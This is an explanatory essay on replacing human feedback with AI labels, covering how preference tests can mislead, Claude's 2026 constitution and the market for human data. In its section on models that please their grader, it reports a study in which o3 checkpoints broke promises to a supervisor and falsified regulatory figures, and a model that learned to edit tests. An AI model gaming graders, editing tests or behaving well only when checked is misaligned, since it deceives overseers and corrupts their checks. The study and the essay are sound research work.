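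More tests of that kind would not settle the matter, because agreement with human labels is a poor guide where those labels may be wrong. Suppose people compare 100 pairs of answers to technical questions. They choose correctly in 80 pairs, and in the other 20 they choose an answer that looks better but contains a mistake they cannot see. A labelling model that always picks the correct answer would agree with people on 80 pairs, while one that always picks the answer people would pick would agree on all 100.

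| Pairs in the test | Agreement with people: model that is always right | Agreement with people: model that predicts people |
|---|---|---|
| The 80 that people judge correctly | 100% | 100% |
| All 100 | 80% | 100% |

The test does not distinguish between the two models on the easier pairs, and it ranks the worse supervisor higher on the full set. A developer who used it to choose the labelling model would pick the one that fails on the work people need help with.

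Researchers can avoid this problem when they can check answers without relying on human opinion, such as with a program's tests or a proof checker. *Who Judges Matters* mentions work that used such tasks to separate a judge's bias from real differences in quality. Experts can also help. Researchers found the gap between AI judges and clinical specialists only because the specialists could judge the answers. However, most questions about harm have no automatic check, and if work were beyond every expert's understanding, no specialist could judge it.

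### Models that learn to please their grader

The second condition, that the supervisor stays aligned, is harder to check than the first, because a model can give the right answers for the wrong reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies reward-seeking models, which aim to do whatever they believe their grader rewards. The grader can be any process that scores a model's outputs, including a preference model. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one that aims to do what the developer intends. The two behave differently only when the grader is wrong or absent.

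The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run for capabilities that included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

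The documents had to give the two authorities conflicting wishes. In early trials they described only one authority's wishes, and the models inferred that the others wanted the same thing, so a model that followed the grader might have been trying to serve the user.

In the main test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool. It then had to choose between keeping its promise and completing a coding task.

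| Version of o3 | Broke its promise: grader rewards completion | Broke its promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Beliefs about the grader had a modest effect on whether the model kept its word early in training, but largely determined it by late in training. The pattern was the same in a second task, where the model could falsify figures in a regulatory report.

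Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the late version of o3 sided with the grader against users, leadership or the law more than the early version did. When the documents set two authorities other than the grader against each other, the gap changed comparatively little, so later versions had probably not just become better at absorbing whatever they read.

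Another comparison was between gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and a copy that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had trained the copy. On one style of code, the original shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating copy by 86. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the copy had apparently learned a general habit of satisfying graders.

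The evidence is limited because the upward trend comes from one training run of one family of models, and the tasks were mostly short and simple. The extra training on invented documents may have changed the models in unintended ways, although that would not easily explain why the effect grew between the early and late versions. However, Højmark and colleagues cite signs of the same tendency elsewhere. For instance, early training snapshots of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted their answers accordingly.

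All of this can also happen with graders that don't use AI preference labels. Højmark and colleagues think the main cause is reinforcement learning on outcomes, where an automated grader rewards results such as code that passes its tests. RLHF also uses a grader, a preference model trained on human labels, and an assistant can learn to give the answers that model scores highly. The problem is therefore no reason to prefer RLHF to Constitutional AI.

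If a model earns reward by predicting its grader, this weakens the case for relying on AI supervision beyond human judgement in two ways. First, adding cheap labels doesn't fix the problem, because a model that predicts its grader correctly gets full reward on every new example, leaving training nothing to correct. Second, the labelling model may itself have been trained this way. If it judges carefully because it expects somebody to check its labels, its good record on checkable work is weak evidence of how it judges work that nobody can check. No experiment has yet shown a labelling model in Constitutional AI behaving like this, but testing its agreement with human labels would not reveal this behaviour.

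### Less human feedback can mean less human observation

Bai and colleagues warned that their method makes it easier to deploy systems that people have barely observed. They also noted that scaling supervision automates decisions further and may obscure them.

The risk grows with the proposed next step of letting AI feedback take over the regular updates that keep the preference model current as the assistant changes. The assistant's behaviour could then change in each of many rounds of training without anyone reading its answers along the way.

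Bai and colleagues offered written reasoning as a safeguard. If the labelling model explains each choice, people can read a sample of its explanations and see how it applies the principles. This helps with misread principles and clumsy wording, but less with reward-seeking, because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down. A team that saves money on labels therefore has reason to spend some of it on people who watch what the assistant does.

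## Do AI developers still pay for human data?

The leading AI developers were still buying large amounts of human data in 2026, even though models could by then write and rank answers far more cheaply than people. They included Anthropic, which invented Constitutional AI and now gives its constitution a more central role in training than before.

### Claude's constitution of 2026

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the list of separate principles behind its earlier Claude models with one continuous document. *I read the Claude Constitution so you don't have to* (Jankowski, 2026) gives the new document's length as 84 pages and 23,000 words. The constitution's lead authors are Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith. Anthropic also credits three other people by name, "several Claude models" and many other contributors.

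Anthropic had trained a model on Claude's constitution before publishing it. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts that in late 2025 Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce the document, and that Anthropic's Amanda Askell then confirmed it had been used in training.

Anthropic says Claude uses the constitution to make four kinds of training data: material that helps it learn the document, conversations in which the document might be relevant, answers that fit the document's values, and rankings of possible answers. A model already made the last two kinds in 2022, but the red-team prompts still came partly from crowdworkers. Developers may need fewer people to think up situations if a model can write relevant conversations from the constitution.

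The new constitution mostly explains reasons, whereas the old one only gave instructions. Anthropic argues that a model trained on a narrow rule may learn something much broader from it. In its example, a model trained to recommend professional help whenever a user raises an emotional topic, even when this doesn't help the user, might learn to put protecting itself ahead of the user's needs. Anthropic's April 2022 assistants had learned a similar fault from human labels and recommended therapy too readily.

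If explanations generalise better than rules, people can write one text that the model applies to many cases. But Anthropic also gives Claude narrower guidelines on subjects such as medical advice and cybersecurity, and says these often reflect "detailed knowledge or context" that the model lacks by default. A general principle can't supply that knowledge, so somebody who has it must write it down.

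Anthropic did not say in its announcement how much synthetic data it generates with the constitution, or how much human preference data it still uses. It also did not say whether people check the model's rankings, or whether the model reads all 84 pages before it ranks two answers.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which summarises a risk report by Anthropic, gives one indication of how much human feedback the company collects. It reports that roughly 50,000 people used Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. They generated around 133 million exchanges, or about 2,700 each.

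Many of these exchanges may not have produced preference labels, because most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. The total may also include exchanges by Anthropic's own staff, who used the same platforms. But if only one exchange in a thousand led to a preference label, those eleven months produced about as many labels as the 135,296 helpfulness labels of 2022. Anthropic therefore probably still uses human feedback, although nobody outside the company can tell what share of it trains the preference models.

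### What published recipes use

Developers who publish their methods let models do much of the work. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes a different balance for each type of data:

| Type of data | Who supplies it |
|---|---|
| Example answers | Mostly models, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems |
| Preference labels | Models do about as well as people in academic studies, but frontier laboratories still value human labels |
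| Tests | People create the questions and correct answers, and models do much of the scoring |

Models have replaced people most completely in writing example answers, partly because the datasets have grown so much. Alpaca, released in 2023, has 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens. Tülu 3, a later open recipe with synthetic datasets for mathematics, code and instruction-following, has more than a million examples and about 500 million tokens. That is roughly 375 million words, which nearly 190 people writing full time at 1,000 words an hour would need a year to produce. Lambert adds that strong models now write better answers than most human writers can at that scale.

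Published practice varies more for preference labels. UltraFeedback, the first prominent synthetic preference dataset, helped make DPO popular. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 relies on human annotators, Skywork-Reward-V2 combines human and AI labels, and Rufus-Air reuses an existing reward model.

Some recent recipes replace part of the preference labelling with a more detailed signal. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes an answer, and a teacher model calculates how probable it would have found each token the student chose. The signal for one token is

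signal = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the signal is +1.10, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it only 0.05, the signal is −1.39. A 1,000-token answer yields 1,000 such signals, whereas a preference label records only which of two whole answers was preferred. Lambert names Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the leading models trained with new forms of distillation.

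The method works only if the teacher has information the student lacks. The teacher is usually a stronger model, but it can be the same model with extra information in its prompt. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used the second approach for its Composer 2.5 model, which reviewed records of its own coding attempts with a prompt that listed common bugs. This is close to the critique stage of Constitutional AI, with a list of bugs in place of the principles, and someone still has to decide which bugs to list.

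Published recipes may be misleading about how much human data the largest developers use. Lambert writes that frontier laboratories treat human preference data as a "competitive moat", an advantage that rivals cannot easily copy. AI labels offer little such advantage, because any rival can buy labels from a similar model for about a cent each. A laboratory may therefore pay for human labels that improve its assistant only slightly, and it has good reason not to publish how many it uses.

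### The market for human data

The clearest figures concern Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023 that hires people to train and test AI models. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than in all of 2025. About 91 per cent of this, or $559 million, came from companies that make foundation models, the large general models behind products such as Claude and ChatGPT. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

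Revenue kept rising after June, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors. The figures below are annualised, so they show what the company would take in over a year at its current rate.

| Date | Mercor's annualised gross revenue |
|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $34.6 million |
| End of 2025 | $760 million |
| June 2026 | $2 billion |
| End of October 2026 | $3 billion (estimate) |

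Riley (2026) reports in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* that investors valued Mercor at $20 billion in November 2026, twice its October 2025 valuation.

Gross revenue includes what Mercor pays its contractors. A Chinese account of The Information's reporting, 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026), puts the contractors' share at about two thirds, which would be roughly $410 million in the first half of 2026. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) puts pay for 30,000 contractors at more than $4 million a day. The two accounts roughly agree, since two thirds of $2 billion a year is about $3.7 million a day.

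Every day, Mercor pays its contractors more than 20 times the $175,900 that the original experiment's human helpfulness labels would cost at crowdworker prices.

Mercor is only one supplier, and it may have grown partly by taking business from others. Scale AI, an older and better-known rival, was valued at more than $29 billion when Meta invested in it in 2025, according to 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an investigation of the data trade. Valuations reflect what investors expect, though, not what developers spend. The same investigation describes a similar rush in China, where UniPat, a data company less than a year old, was reportedly negotiating to raise about $300 million at a $2.5 billion valuation. Mercor now wants Chinese customers too and plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

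### What the money buys

In 2022, Anthropic mostly paid crowdworkers to compare chat answers. Developers now spend more on people with professional knowledge. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for a civil rights lawyer, $170 for a condensed matter physicist and up to $120 for a software engineer.

These rates are not typical. Mercor's $4 million a day comes to about $133 per contractor, so either the average contractor works for an hour or so a day, or most earn much less than the advertised rates. People without specialist training still do data work too. Experts make up 30 per cent of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, so the other 70 per cent are presumably non-specialists.

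The experts grade answers in their own field and write tasks that current models fail, along with the criteria for a good answer. They also help build evaluations, which measure whether a model can do a job. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, argues that professional work depends on knowing both how to do a task and how a particular company wants it done, and that no model inherently has either kind of knowledge. Foody runs Mercor and so has an interest in that view. But the claim about company-specific knowledge is hard to dispute, because a company's internal rules may never have appeared in any training data.

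Data companies also sell practice environments, which are working copies of business software where a model can attempt a task from start to finish. A program called a verifier then checks the result, for instance whether the right invoice reached the right customer. In July 2026, Mercor bought Deeptune, whose team had recreated hundreds of business applications as practice environments. Once people have built the environment and the verifier, a model can practise any number of times without a human label. 茄子 notes that some researchers therefore expect environments to replace human feedback in certain areas. Mercor, however, maintains that experts remain irreplaceable in complex, high-risk fields such as law.

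In China, a record of how a user moved through an application can cost 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), according to 硅星人. A complete record of someone doing a piece of work can cost around 10,000 yuan, more than a thousand times the $1.30 price of a crowdworker's label.

Expensive human work can still be poor. OpenAI has stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of coding ability, and 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems checked had substantial faults. A faulty test problem does more damage than a wrong preference label, because developers may judge many models by the same few hundred problems.

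### A rubric as a constitution for one task

The criteria that experts write for a task form a rubric, and a rubric works much like a small constitution. Take an invented example. A tenant asks for a letter to a landlord who has kept a $1,500 deposit without giving a reason. A lawyer writes four criteria and decides how many points each is worth, and a model checks two answers against them:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
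|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct legal deadline for returning a deposit | 4 | Met | Not met |
| Demands the full $1,500 by a stated date | 3 | Met | Met |
| Mentions the tenant's photographs of the flat | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Does not threaten criminal charges | 3 | Met | Not met |
| **Total** | **12** | **10** | **5** |

The reward is the share of points that an answer earns:

reward = points for the criteria met / total points

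Answer A scores 0.83 and answer B scores 0.42. A person writes the standard and a model applies it, as in Constitutional AI, so nobody has to compare the two answers. OpenAI's rule-based rewards work nearly the same way.

A principle from the 2022 constitution would be less useful here. A labelling model told to choose the less harmful letter might penalise the threat but could easily miss a wrong deadline. The first criterion contains the lawyer's knowledge, so the model only needs to check the letter against it.

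The lawyer's rubric covers far fewer cases than a comparison principle, though. Each principle used in 2022 guided thousands of labels on all sorts of requests, while the rubric is useless for the next task, even one about a different dispute between a tenant and a landlord. People therefore have to write more for every new task when they use rubrics, but only when the developer changes the policy if they use a constitution.

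Suppose the lawyer takes an hour and charges $400, and the assistant writes 1,000 answers to the task during training. The human cost is 40 cents per graded answer, less than a third of the $1.30 for a crowdworker's label. But a developer who wants 10,000 such tasks must pay $4 million, about as much as Mercor pays all its contractors in a day. The total bill for human work can therefore rise sharply even as the cost per judgement falls.

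### Two readings of the spending

Developers' spending may show that AI labels have failed to replace people. The laboratories that buy the most human data also have the best labelling models, so they are the least likely to pay people for something a model could do as well. Anthropic has had Constitutional AI since 2022 and is still a leading customer of the data supplier Mercor. Some suppliers still sell human preference labels specifically. 茄子 describes Surge AI, whose workers judged Anthropic's assistants in 2022, as a specialist in high-quality RLHF data and experts' preferences.

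It may instead show that cheap AI labels moved human work to harder tasks. A good rubric becomes more valuable when a model can use it to grade any number of answers for very little money, because the developer can get more training out of it. This fits Lambert's description of the field, in which synthetic data dominates where models are more reliable than people, but people remain essential for tasks at the limit of what models can do and for establishing which answers are correct.

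Total spending on human data doesn't show whether a developer is buying more items or more expensive ones. If a developer replaces 100,000 crowdworker labels at $1.30 each with 1,000 rubrics at $400 each, the number of items people supply falls by 99 per cent, but the bill roughly triples, from $130,000 to $400,000. Buying three times as many crowdworker labels would cost about the same.

Some of the money may not pay for human judgement. 硅星人 mentions reports of suppliers who sell synthetic data with an expert's endorsement. Developers' budgets have also grown, so their spending on people could rise even as it falls as a share of training costs.

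Buyers' own tests are better evidence. 硅星人 reports that model developers have begun to calculate the return on the data they buy and to run ablations, which leave out one part of the training data to see what difference it makes. They have blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be a mess. Developers who check this carefully and keep buying have probably found that some human data adds something their models can't supply.

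On balance, the evidence suggests that human work has shifted from comparing chat answers towards creating tasks, criteria and environments. Developers have changed what they buy as well as how much, and a company that merely found AI labels unreliable would have had little reason to change what it bought. The shift is only partial, however, given the value that frontier laboratories place on human preference data and the number of people on Anthropic's feedback platforms.

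Neither reading provides much evidence about harmlessness, the one area where Constitutional AI originally replaced human labels. A lawyer who writes a task about deposits is teaching a model to be more capable, and Anthropic's 2022 method still relied on people for that. A developer could spend a great deal on such work and still have a model give every harmlessness label.

Developers could settle the question by publishing three things that most of them now keep to themselves:

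| Evidence | If AI labels failed to replace people | If human work moved to harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference labels per model, year by year | Steady or rising, even for ordinary requests | Falling for ordinary requests |
| Contractors' hours, by type of work | Mostly comparing answers | Mostly writing tasks, rubrics and tests |
| The same assistant trained without human preference labels | Clearly worse on ordinary requests | About as good on ordinary requests |

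The last comparison would be the most informative, because a developer might keep buying labels out of habit or caution. Wen and colleagues came close to it in an experiment with a pretrained Claude model, where human labels gave better results in mathematics and code but not in chat or safety.
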